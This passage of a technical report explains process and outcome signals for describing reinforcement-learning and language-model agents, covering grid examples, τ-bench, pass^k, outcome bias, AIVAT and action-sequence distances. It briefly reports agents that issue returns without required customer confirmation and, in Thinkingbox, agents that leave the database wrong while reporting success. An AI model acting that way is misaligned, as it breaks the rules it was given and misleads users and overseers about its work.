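# Process and outcome signals for describing how reinforcement-learning agents behave

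## What an agent does and what it achieves

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for building agents, which are programs that make a series of decisions in an environment and improve by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers describe an agent's behaviour in two broad ways. They can record what it does step by step, meaning the actions it picks, the rule by which it picks them and the situations it passes through, or they can record what it achieves, such as its total reward, a win or a loss, or a task marked solved. The same choice comes up for programs that steer simulated robots or play board games, and for language models that handle customers' requests using software tools. The choice matters because, even on a grid of nine cells, two agents can get equal scores while working quite differently, or different scores while working in much the same way.

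### Three agents on a small grid

An agent starts in the south-west corner of a 3×3 grid and has to reach the north-east corner. At each step it moves one cell north, south, east or west. Every move subtracts 1 point from its score, and entering the goal adds 10. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or has made ten moves.

The first agent goes north until it reaches the wall, then east. The second goes east until it reaches the wall, then north. Both reach the goal in four moves and score 10 − 4 = 6 points. Their paths share only the start and goal cells.

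In this example, each cell is a *state*, each move is an *action*, and the points for a move are its *reward*. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. For the policy "north until the wall, then east", every probability is 0 or 1. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the state in which it ends is the *terminal state*. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions. The *return* is the total reward the agent collects in the episode, which is 6 for both here.

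*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the return a little more generally, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the return is the plain total. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so a discounted return depends slightly on how long the route was.

Murphy also writes out how a trajectory τ comes about. Leaving the rewards aside, its probability is

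p(τ) = p₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · p(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

The factors alternate between the policy's probability of each action and the environment's probability of the state that follows. On the small grid, the environment's factors are all 1, so each of the two policies has only one trajectory. On an icy grid, where a move sometimes slides the agent sideways, one policy would produce many trajectories, and an observer would need many episodes to see how it behaves.

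A third agent moves north, north, east, south, east and then north. It visits every cell that the first agent visits, plus two more, and reaches the goal after six moves with a return of 4.

A *process signal* measures how an agent acts during an episode, using its actions, the states it visits or the whole trajectory. Examples are the list of moves and the share of time the agent spends in each cell. An *outcome signal* measures what the episode achieved. The returns 6, 6 and 4 are outcome signals, and so is a win flag that is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. All three agents score 1 on that flag. The two kinds of signal overlap slightly. The number of moves is a fact about the process, but it affects the return only because this grid subtracts reward for each move. Without that penalty, all three agents would have a return of 10.

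Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, made the same distinction on a busier grid of 8×8 cells, where an agent had to reach a goal, preferably after collecting three fuel pods, while an adversary chased it. They called success or failure the agent's *outcome*. Its *strategy* at any moment was the milestone it reached next, such as the fuel pod closest to the goal, and its *behaviour* was strategy and outcome together. They then trained a decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, to predict each one. The first tree predicted the outcome from the starting layout alone with 87% accuracy, but only 66% when successes and failures counted equally. The second used the changing positions during successful episodes to predict the strategy with 78% accuracy, but only 44% when every strategy counted equally.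 Both scores were lower with equal weighting because the trees predicted common cases better than rare ones.

### Turning a policy into a description

Comparing agents requires a description of each and a measure of the distance between descriptions. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) defines a *behaviour characterisation* as a function b: Π → B, where Π is the set of policies and B is a space of descriptions, together with a function d that assigns a number to any two descriptions. The function d must be non-negative and symmetric, so that d(x, y) = d(y, x). Ideally, its value increases as the behaviour of the two policies becomes more different.

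These requirements are weak. The distance need not satisfy the triangle inequality, under which going through a third description is never shorter than going directly. Two different policies can also have distance 0. The function b can be random, since in practice one often has to build the description from episodes sampled by running the policy.

Almost anything can serve as a description, so the difficulty is in choosing one. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the most detailed description is the rule itself. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes this down by listing the policy's action probabilities on a finite set of states. *AutoQD* (2025) uses the *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy visits each pair of state and action. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) summarizes each trajectory,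 for example by its final state, its sequence of actions or its total reward, and then describes the policy by how often each value of the summary occurs. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a trained neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and the average over several episodes represents the policy. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) gives a simpler example, the agent's final coordinates, compared by straight-line distance. By that measure, all three agents on the small grid are identical.

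Kanervisto and colleagues rightly include the return in their list of characterisations, since the definition isn't limited to process signals. An outcome signal is also a behaviour characterisation, though usually a very coarse one. The table below lists characterisations from fine to coarse and compares the first agent with each of the other two. The first row relies on the fact that the zigzag agent's policy would send it north in the two cells it never enters.

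| Signal | First agent and second agent | First agent and zigzag agent | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities in every state | Differ in 4 of 8 cells | Differ in 2 of 8 cells | How the environment responds |
| Visited states | Distance 0.60 | Distance 0.29 | Choices in cells the agent never enters; the order of visits |
| Trajectory summary (here, number of moves) | 4 and 4 | 4 and 6 | Which cells the agent crossed |
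| Terminal state | Same cell | Same cell | The route and its cost |
| Return | 6 and 6 | 6 and 4 | When each reward came, and for what |
| Win flag | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | The size of the return |

The distances in the second row compare the share of time steps that each agent spends in each cell, counting the start and the goal. Each is a *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two agents' shares. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the agents have no cells in common. The first and second agents each spend a fifth of their time in each of three cells that the other never enters, so the distance between them is ½ × 6 × ⅕ = 0.6.

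The first agent matches the second in return, but the cells it visits are closer to those of the zigzag agent, which covers the same ground and then wanders. Both comparisons are valid. A designer who worries about wasted moves would care about return, while a designer with a fragile object in the north-west corner would care about which cells the agent visits.

Each coarser signal discards information. If the zigzag agent's policy sent it west instead of north from the south-east corner, only the first row would change, because the agent never visits that corner. The win flag, the coarsest signal, is the same for returns of 6 and 4. Pacchiano and colleagues note that two different trajectories may have the same summary. Nothing computed from that summary alone can then tell the trajectories apart.

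The rows are only roughly ordered, though. Terminal state and return are adjacent, but neither determines the other. The first and the zigzag agents end in the same cell with different returns, and in a grid with two exits that give the same reward, agents could get equal returns but end in different states. The finest row is also not necessarily the best one for comparing agents. Kanervisto and colleagues argue that comparing action probabilities can mislead, since the same difference in actions may change everything in one environment and nothing in another.

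### Language-model agents and τ-bench

Many of the agents that researchers now evaluate are *language-model agents*, in which a language model acts in an environment over many steps, usually by calling tools. It might search a database, edit a file or send a message, read the result, and decide what to do next. The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment, and it manages the model's history, tools and planning. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) quotes an example from a coding product's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of the term and notes that some writers keep the older word "scaffold" for the parts that developers assemble before the agent runs. "Harness" can also mean the software that runs an evaluation.

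The harness matters when describing behaviour. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), updating the harness can change which tools are available, how much history the model receives and when the loop stops, even though the model stays the same. In the terms of the grid, the model and the harness together determine a language-model agent's policy. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* takes the same view. It also distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

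A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This report refers repeatedly to *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service. The agent gets tools for reading and changing a company's database, and a document of rules. (The paper calls this document a policy, but it is unrelated to the policy π.) A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The original study trained no agents, but tested existing commercial and open models on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

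In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the correct result is to return the bottle and change nothing else. The reward is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, with that return as the only change, and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise, the reward is 0. The agent may look up any records in any order and choose how to word its messages.

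This reward works like the win flag in the grid world, except that it depends on the state of a database instead of on reaching the north-east corner. Yao and colleagues accepted that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode, since an agent could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm it, which the rules forbid. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) later found in *Beyond Task Completion* that improper successes of this general kind were common. The score can also misjudge the outcome itself. The Princeton page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

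The benchmark has since grown. Sierra, the company behind it, announced τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. In τ²-bench, the agent has to coordinate with a user who also acts. Harbor's packaged version, *tau3-bench* (2026), has 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecom and banking. Scoring by the final state has continued. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) used that score alone to stay consistent with how researchers usually report τ-bench results, but noted that it overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

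Recent language-model agents can behave like the zigzag agent. *DetourBench* (2026) gave four existing language models 40 problems in two versions. One version included a sentence naming a useful view of the data. The other omitted the sentence, but the view was just as available and the correct answer was the same. In 176 matched pairs of runs, the agent succeeded on both versions, so a win flag would show no difference. But without the sentence, the agents' attainment, which compares their runs with the exact minimum number of actions, fell from 0.763 to 0.637, and their reads of material outside the task's scope rose from 0.91 to 2.72 on average.

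Unlike the grid agents, language models also produce written reasoning. This reasoning is an imperfect process signal because it does not always match how the model reached its answer. *GroundEval* (2026) therefore scores only what an outside observer can see the agent do. It is also safer to read "process" below as observable behavior, unless a study explicitly uses the reasoning text.

### Measuring an agent and training it

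The words *process* and *outcome* are also used in "process supervision" and "outcome supervision", which are kinds of training feedback and are easily confused with the first use. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as feedback in which the learner receives the reward of each step, and outcome supervision as feedback in which it receives only the cumulative reward of the whole trajectory. For the first agent on the grid, process supervision would supply −1, −1, −1 and +9, and outcome supervision would supply only their sum, 6.

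Developers can use process and outcome signals to train an agent, which changes its policy, or to measure it, which does not. The signal they choose for training does not determine the one they choose for measurement. A developer can train an agent only on final wins and then describe it by the states it visits, or give it feedback at every step and report only its win rate. The subject here is measurement, so training studies are relevant only where they show what can be learned from one kind of signal about the other.

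*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models, which score candidate solutions, on mathematics problems. Models trained on judgements of each step picked better solutions than those trained on outcomes. Checking only the final answer also approved solutions that reached it by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained on outcomes came close to step-by-step feedback, but expected this to hold less well outside mathematics, because a wrong step there is less likely to spoil the answer. Customer service is plainly such a case, since a refund is the same whether or not the agent asked before issuing it.

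Measuring the process is also easier than explaining the result. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) argues that the term "process evaluation" conflates three tasks: predicting an agent's next action, estimating uncertainty about the task as a whole, and working out which step caused the success or failure. The first can go well even when the third is infeasible. A full list of the zigzag agent's moves shows that it turned south at its fourth step, but working out how much that turn hurt the result also requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had gone east.

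## Outcome signals: returns, win flags and terminal states

Outcome signals are easy to collect because an evaluator can record only how the episode ended and ignore which step mattered. But a single result depends on chance as well as on the agent, so evaluators usually average over many episodes, and the number of episodes limits what they can conclude.

### Mean return

The *mean return* is the average return over a set of episodes. If the return has standard deviation σ across episodes, the mean over T independent episodes has a standard error of σ/√T, which is roughly how far the mean tends to fall from the policy's true expected return. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

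An agent's mean return reflects how often it succeeds and how well it does, but not how widely its returns vary. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, imagine a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest. A second robot cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day and has the same mean return. Most owners would probably prefer the second. Flageat and colleagues therefore suggest ranking policies by a lower confidence bound, P − αs, where P is the mean return, s is a measure of spread, and the user picks α according to how much they dislike variation.

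For the spread s, they favour the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their own median, because a few unusual episodes barely affect it. But here the unusual episodes are the burned eggs, so this measure misses the difference between the robots. Suppose a superb breakfast scores 100, a burned one 0, and each of the steady robot's breakfasts 85. Both robots then have a median absolute deviation of 0, so the bound is 85 for both, whatever the value of α. The standard deviation is about 36 for the erratic robot and 0 for the steady one, so with α = 1 their bounds are 49 and 85.

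### Win flags and sample sizes

The average of a win flag over a set of episodes is the *win rate*, and a pass mark on a task can be averaged the same way. The standard error of a win rate p over n independent games is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 50% win rate over 100 games, this is 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

Telling two agents apart takes far more games. Suppose that one agent's true win rate is 50% and another's is 55%. Evaluators commonly want a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, which means that it would detect the difference in 80% of experiments. The number of episodes needed for each agent is about

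n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With only 100 games per agent, the test would detect the difference about 11% of the time. Detecting a difference half as large with 80% power would take about four times as many games.

This calculation assumes independent episodes, but benchmarks for language-model agents often run each task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to account for this. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

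τ²/M + q/(NM),

where τ² is the variance of the true success probability across tasks and q is the average variance of a single run within a task. Extra runs reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the pass rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3, about 2.9 times as large. Given how the simulation drew the tasks, even unlimited runs would have left an error of about 6.5 points. The remedy is more tasks, unless the evaluator cares only about those 20, in which case the first term drops out.

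An average can also rise while results on many tasks get worse. Milletarì and Kundu compared the language model Qwen3.8-27B before and after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Its overall pass rate on 104 banking support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its pass rate fell on 28 of them, although some of those drops may be noise. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) compares results task by task, using McNemar's test among other tools. The test counts the tasks that become consistently solved (b) and those that stop being consistently solved (c). The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The statistic is 10 for an agent that gains 30 tasks and loses 10, but only 0.4 for one that gains 22 and loses 18.

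A win flag also treats every failure alike. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from a consistent strategy or from an agent that sometimes fails catastrophically. A win rate depends on the test conditions, such as the opponents in a game or the mix of tasks in a benchmark.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures summarize repeated attempts at the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability ρ, then

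pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k and pass^k = ρ^k.

With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary pass rate. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k in 2021 to evaluate code generation. It suits programming because a developer can generate several programs, run the tests and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k with τ-bench because a customer service agent has to succeed with every customer.

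A benchmark score is the average of these values over tasks, so agents with the same pass rate can get very different scores:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves half the tasks 80% of the time and the rest 20% of the time | 50% | 84% | 16% |
| Solves every task 50% of the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

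To estimate these probabilities, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The unbiased estimates use the number of ways to choose k runs from the n:

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k).

For example, if an agent succeeds in two of four runs, there are six possible pairs of runs. Five pairs contain at least one success, and in one, both runs succeed, so the estimates are 5/6 for pass@2 and 1/6 for pass^2. Squaring the pass rate would give 1/4 for pass^2. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this is too high on average because it effectively lets the same successful run count twice.

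The formulas also require independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* warns against counting the test cases within a single program as separate attempts. When agents change a database, an earlier attempt can help or hurt a later one, so Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, reset the database before every attempt.

Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 business tasks, and they ran each one 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts (its pass^20). For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%, so the two models were 9 points apart in pass rate but 30 points apart in pass^20. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Its pass rate was 51.7%, and if every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about two in a million. So it must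 be very reliable on some tasks and quite unreliable on others.

Even 20 runs leave room for doubt about an agent's success rate on a single task. An agent with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu point out that when every run fails, putting the observed rate into the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests that the true rate is known exactly.

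### Luck and outcome bias

On the icy version of the small grid, an agent can slide away from the goal after choosing the best move, or towards it after choosing a bad one. This luck averages out over enough episodes, but in any one episode the same decision can lead to a win or a loss.

People often judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve the patient's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of those who had it. Two versions of this description differed only in whether the patient survived. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when he survived and −0.05 when he died.

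The bias also appeared in gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where a decision maker could have no hidden knowledge. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even when he declined it. Participants rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

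Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was larger than in the original study, where participants saw both versions and many said they had repeated their earlier rating. It also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, though most participants thought they should.

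Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. The evaluator of an opaque agent is often in that position. But in a game with known odds, an evaluator who has the agent's policy can separate much of the luck from the skill.

### Removing luck with AIVAT

A program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Professionals consider that margin huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

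Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, describe a way to get more from each hand. The name stands for "action-informed value assessment tool". The method starts with a value function u, which estimates how many chips a player will end up winning after a given card or action. For each random event whose probabilities the evaluator knows, it adds a correction to the result:

correction = Σₐ σ(a)u(a) − u(o).

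Here σ(a) is the probability of each possible event a, and o is the event that occurred. The correction is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. Its average is zero because the average of u(o) equals the sum in front of it. If u is a poor guide to the game, the correction removes less of the luck but still doesn't bias the estimate.

An earlier method, MIVAT, made this correction only for chance events such as the deal. AIVAT also makes it for the agent's own choices. This is possible because good poker players randomize, and an evaluator who knows the policy knows the probability of each action, just as they know the probability of each card.

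Suppose an agent is equally likely to receive a strong hand, worth 4 chips on average, or a weak one, worth −4. With a strong hand, it raises half the time, for an average of 5 chips, and calls half the time, for an average of 3. In one game, it gets a strong hand, raises and wins 5 chips. The correction for the cards is 0 − 4 = −4, the correction for the raise is 4 − 5 = −1, and the adjusted result is 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. If it had called and won 3 chips, the adjusted result would have been 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. Both results equal the agent's true average, so with perfect estimates one game would be enough to measure it.

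AIVAT uses the policy in a second way. The opponent can't see the agent's private cards, so the opponent would have acted the same way if the agent had held other cards and made the same moves. AIVAT therefore replaces the single result with an average over all the hands the agent might have held:

base value = Σ π(z′)v(z′) / Σ π(z′).

Each z′ is an alternative ending with different private cards, v(z′) is the number of chips the agent would have won, and π(z′) is the probability that the deal and the agent's policy would have led to that ending. The corrections average over possible hands in a similar way.

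Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit hold'em that a program played against itself. The standard deviation per hand was 26.0 chips for the raw results, 21.3 with corrections for chance alone and 8.1 with AIVAT. The number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs only about a tenth as many as the raw results do. The gain depends on the value function. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker for which they could compute good values, the standard deviation fell by 99.8% in self-play, but only by 48% to 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method worked even better for the stronger poker program DeepStack.

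Removing luck can change the sign of a result. The program Pluribus played 10,000 hands in games with five human professionals. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that its raw result was a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. With one established choice of value function, this gave a loss of 98 with a standard error of 85, hardly better than the raw 88. Part of the difference from the AIVAT estimate may come from the value functions, but Burch and colleagues' figures, which use the same value function throughout, also show that knowing the policy matters a great deal.

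Kim and Sandholm's main finding is that the estimate is unbiased only if the evaluator fixes the value function before looking at the results. By fitting value functions to the same Pluribus hands they were evaluating, they obtained estimates that every player had won and, with other functions, that every player had lost, all with very small p-values.

AIVAT measures outcomes using process information. It estimates only how much an agent wins on average, but it requires the agent's probabilities for the actions the agent took and for those it could have taken.

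### The terminal state

The terminal state is a borderline case. It is a result, but it can contain much more information than a score, depending on which parts of the environment the analyst records.

Suppose a vase stands in the north-west corner of the small grid and breaks if an agent enters that cell. The agent that goes north first breaks it, and the agent that goes east first doesn't. If the analyst records only position, the two agents' terminal states are identical. If the analyst also records the condition of the vase, the terminal states differ and show whether each agent entered that cell. In the extreme case, the state includes a log of every move, so the terminal state contains the whole trajectory.

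Thinkingbox comes close to this. Its formal state includes the company's database, the simulated user's private information and a log of events relevant to grading. After each run, a program extracts the changes the agent made and applies a set of checks, each scored 0 or 1. The final score is the product of the check scores, so one failure makes it 0. An agent that issues the right refund but also alters another customer's order fails. Even so, Li and colleagues meant to grade results rather than the steps taken to reach them, so they removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls.

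Choosing what to record about a terminal state takes knowledge of the environment. Kanervisto and colleagues note that a robot's final coordinates have worked well as a description in some research, but that the approach is limited to environments with such an obvious summary. A poker player's style would be hard to infer from the final cards and chips. A terminal state is best classed as an outcome signal when it records only what the task was meant to change, and it comes closer to a process signal as it includes more side effects and history.

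### The case for outcome signals

Outcome signals are easy to compute because a return or a win flag is one number per episode, and computing it doesn't require access to the policy. In their comparison of ways to describe agents, Kanervisto and colleagues rate returns as needing little computation and usable in any environment with any set of actions, but low in expressiveness. An evaluator can use the same win rate for a neural network, a hand-written program and a person, even though their internal workings have almost nothing in common.

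Outcome signals are also close to what users want. A customer who asks for a refund cares whether the money arrives, and usually not whether the agent looked up the order before the account. Grading the final database gives credit for every valid route, whereas a score based on similarity to one reference route would penalize the agent that goes east first on the small grid, although its route is just as good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that comparing databases removes subjectivity from the grading of τ-bench. The grading can still be wrong, as the faults in the airline tasks show, and it can pass an agent that broke the rules.

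Superficial process signals can be worse guides than outcome signals. In Thinkingbox, many failed runs ended cleanly after valid tool calls. In about 10% of failures, averaged across models, the agent successfully changed a record but left the database in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. Counting valid tool calls would have missed these failures, but checking the final database caught them.

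## Process signals taken from actions

An evaluator with access to two policies can compare their action probabilities directly, while one with only recordings has to work from the actions the agents happened to take. In both cases, the result depends heavily on which situations the comparison includes.

### Comparing policies in one state

Suppose that an agent can go left or right in some state. Policy A goes left with probability 0.9, and policy B goes left with probability 0.6. The total variation distance between them is

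½ × (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3.

Suppose an observer sees one action and has to guess which of the two policies produced it. If both are equally likely, the best possible guess is right (1 + 0.3)/2 = 65% of the time.

The *KL divergence* from A to B is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when A chooses the actions:

KL(A‖B) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226.

It measures how quickly evidence builds up. After A has made 20 independent choices in this state, the log-odds in favour of A have risen by 20 × 0.226 ≈ 4.5 on average, or odds of about 90 to 1.

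KL divergence depends on which policy chooses the actions. When B does, KL(B‖A) is about 0.311. A behaviour characterisation needs a symmetric distance, so evaluators often average KL(A‖B) and KL(B‖A). KL divergence is infinite if one policy sometimes takes an action the other never takes. On the small grid, one agent always goes north from the start and the other always goes east, so their total variation distance there is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite.

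The *Jensen–Shannon distance* avoids both problems. It uses the KL divergence from each policy to the average of the two, which here goes left with probability 0.75. The distance is the square root of the mean of these two divergences. With base-2 logarithms it is always between 0 and 1, and for A and B it is 0.30.

### Which states to compare

A policy covers every state, so an evaluator has to combine many of these distances into one number. Excluding the goal, the agent that goes north first and the agent that goes east first make the same choice in the four cells along the north and east walls and different choices in the other four. Their average total variation distance is 0.5 over all eight cells, 0 over the cells where they agree and 1 over the cells where they differ. The average can therefore range from 0 to 1, depending on which cells the evaluator includes.

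One option is to use the same fixed set of states for every pair of agents. This is cheap and makes the distances comparable, but the set may include states that no agent reaches. Another is to take the largest distance in any state, as Kanervisto and colleagues did in one of their experiments:

d(π, π′) = maxₛ ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|.

This works as a guarantee that the policies are close everywhere, but a single odd state can determine the result.

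An evaluator can also weight each state by how often an agent visits it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such weights to calculate how much a policy loses by choosing wrongly in several states. With these weights, a disagreement between two agents counts much more in a frequently visited state than in a rarely visited one. But the two agents may visit different states, so the evaluator must decide whose visits to use.

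### The chain rule for trajectories

Comparing whole trajectories settles the weights. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, apply this to language-model agents, whose choice at step t depends on the whole history hₜ up to that point. If two agents face the same tasks in the same environment, the environment's factors are identical for both. They cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving

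log [P_A(τ)/P_B(τ)] = Σₜ log [π_A(aₜ|hₜ)/π_B(aₜ|hₜ)].

The KL divergence between the trajectory distributions is the average of this sum over episodes run by A. At any given history, A draws its action from its own policy, so the average of the log-ratio there is the KL divergence between the two policies at that history. Therefore,

KL(P_A‖P_B) = E_A [Σₜ KL(π_A(·|hₜ) ‖ π_B(·|hₜ))],

where E_A is the average over A's own episodes.

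For example, suppose that going left in the earlier choice ends the episode, and going right leads to a room with two exits. In the room, A picks each exit half the time, and B picks the nearer one 90% of the time. The KL divergence from A to B in the room is 0.511, but A enters the room in only a tenth of its episodes, so the total is 0.226 + 0.1 × 0.511 ≈ 0.277. From B to A, the room has a weight of 0.4 because B enters it in 40% of its episodes, and the total is 0.311 + 0.4 × 0.368 ≈ 0.458.

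Because the environment's probabilities cancel, nobody has to know them. The environment still matters because it helps determine which histories occur. An action counts in full even if it has no effect, since the trajectory includes the agent's choices as well as the states.

Measuring this quantity takes a lot of computation because every agent has to run and every other agent has to score its episodes. Fujikawa and colleagues did this for eight existing language models on 988 household tasks in a text simulator, so each model scored 7,904 episodes. Their Agent Behavior Maps avoid new runs by scoring all agents on one shared set of recorded episodes, but they can't measure differences in situations that those episodes never reach.

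### Comparisons that need only logs

Many commercial language models are available only through services that don't return the probability of a given action, but an evaluator can still compare the recorded sequences of actions.

Suppose a customer service agent looks up the customer, looks up the order, checks the product, asks for confirmation and issues the return. The table compares this sequence with three variants, using the four measures that Fujikawa and colleagues chose.

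| Measure | Issues the return before asking | Checks the product before the order | Looks up the order twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon distance between action frequencies | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Edit distance, divided by the longer length | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Share of adjacent action pairs that only one agent used | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Different first action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *edit distance* is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. It is 2 for each reordered sequence, or 0.40 after dividing by the sequence length of 5. To compare adjacent pairs, the evaluator lists each action with the one that follows it. The original agent and the one that issues the return too early have six distinct pairs between them, of which they share two, so the distance is 4/6.

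Action frequencies can't show whether the agent asked before it acted. Edit distance and adjacent pairs both detect the change in sequence, but neither measures how much it matters. Issuing a return without permission is a serious mistake, while checking the product before the order is probably harmless. Both changes have the same edit distance, and the second has the larger distance in adjacent pairs.

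The first action is a crude measure, but *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which compares repeated runs of the same language-model agent, points out that first actions are directly comparable because all runs start from the same prompt. Later actions may differ only because earlier ones led to different situations.

All these measures depend on what counts as the same action. Fujikawa and colleagues classify actions by the leading verb or the name of the function or tool, so two searches for different things count as the same type of action. If the evaluator instead includes the full text of each search, a trivial change in wording makes two searches count as different actions.

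Action sequences of unequal length are also hard to compare. *COGENT* (2026), which compares simulated users with real people, warns about an edit distance that cuts off the unmatched end of the longer sequence, because it can make an agent that gives up early look very similar to a person who finished the task. Adding up action counts across episodes gives more influence to long episodes, which contribute more actions. The agents in that study were also limited to 30 steps, while the human recordings ran to their full length.

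Game developers use such measures to check whether an agent plays like a person. *Stack more levels* (2026) compared Super Mario agents with 95 human recordings that the agents had not trained on. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to run, kill enemies or collect coins almost never matched the human's exact action. Agents trained directly to imitate people came closest in both exact actions and overall action frequencies. But they had trouble developing distinct styles of play, because the human recordings didn't separate clearly by style.

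### Playstyle Distance

Overall action frequencies mix up an agent's choices with the situations it meets. One racing driver may brake more than another only because their track has more corners. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, deal with this by comparing actions only in situations that both players met. Their measure, *Playstyle Distance*, needs recordings of what each player saw and did, but not the policies. It works as follows:

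1. A neural network assigns each observation, usually four consecutive screens, to one of about a million discrete states. Raw screens hardly ever repeat exactly, so without this step there may be nothing to compare. The network learns to reconstruct the screen and predict the player's action, which encourages it to keep the details that matter for both.
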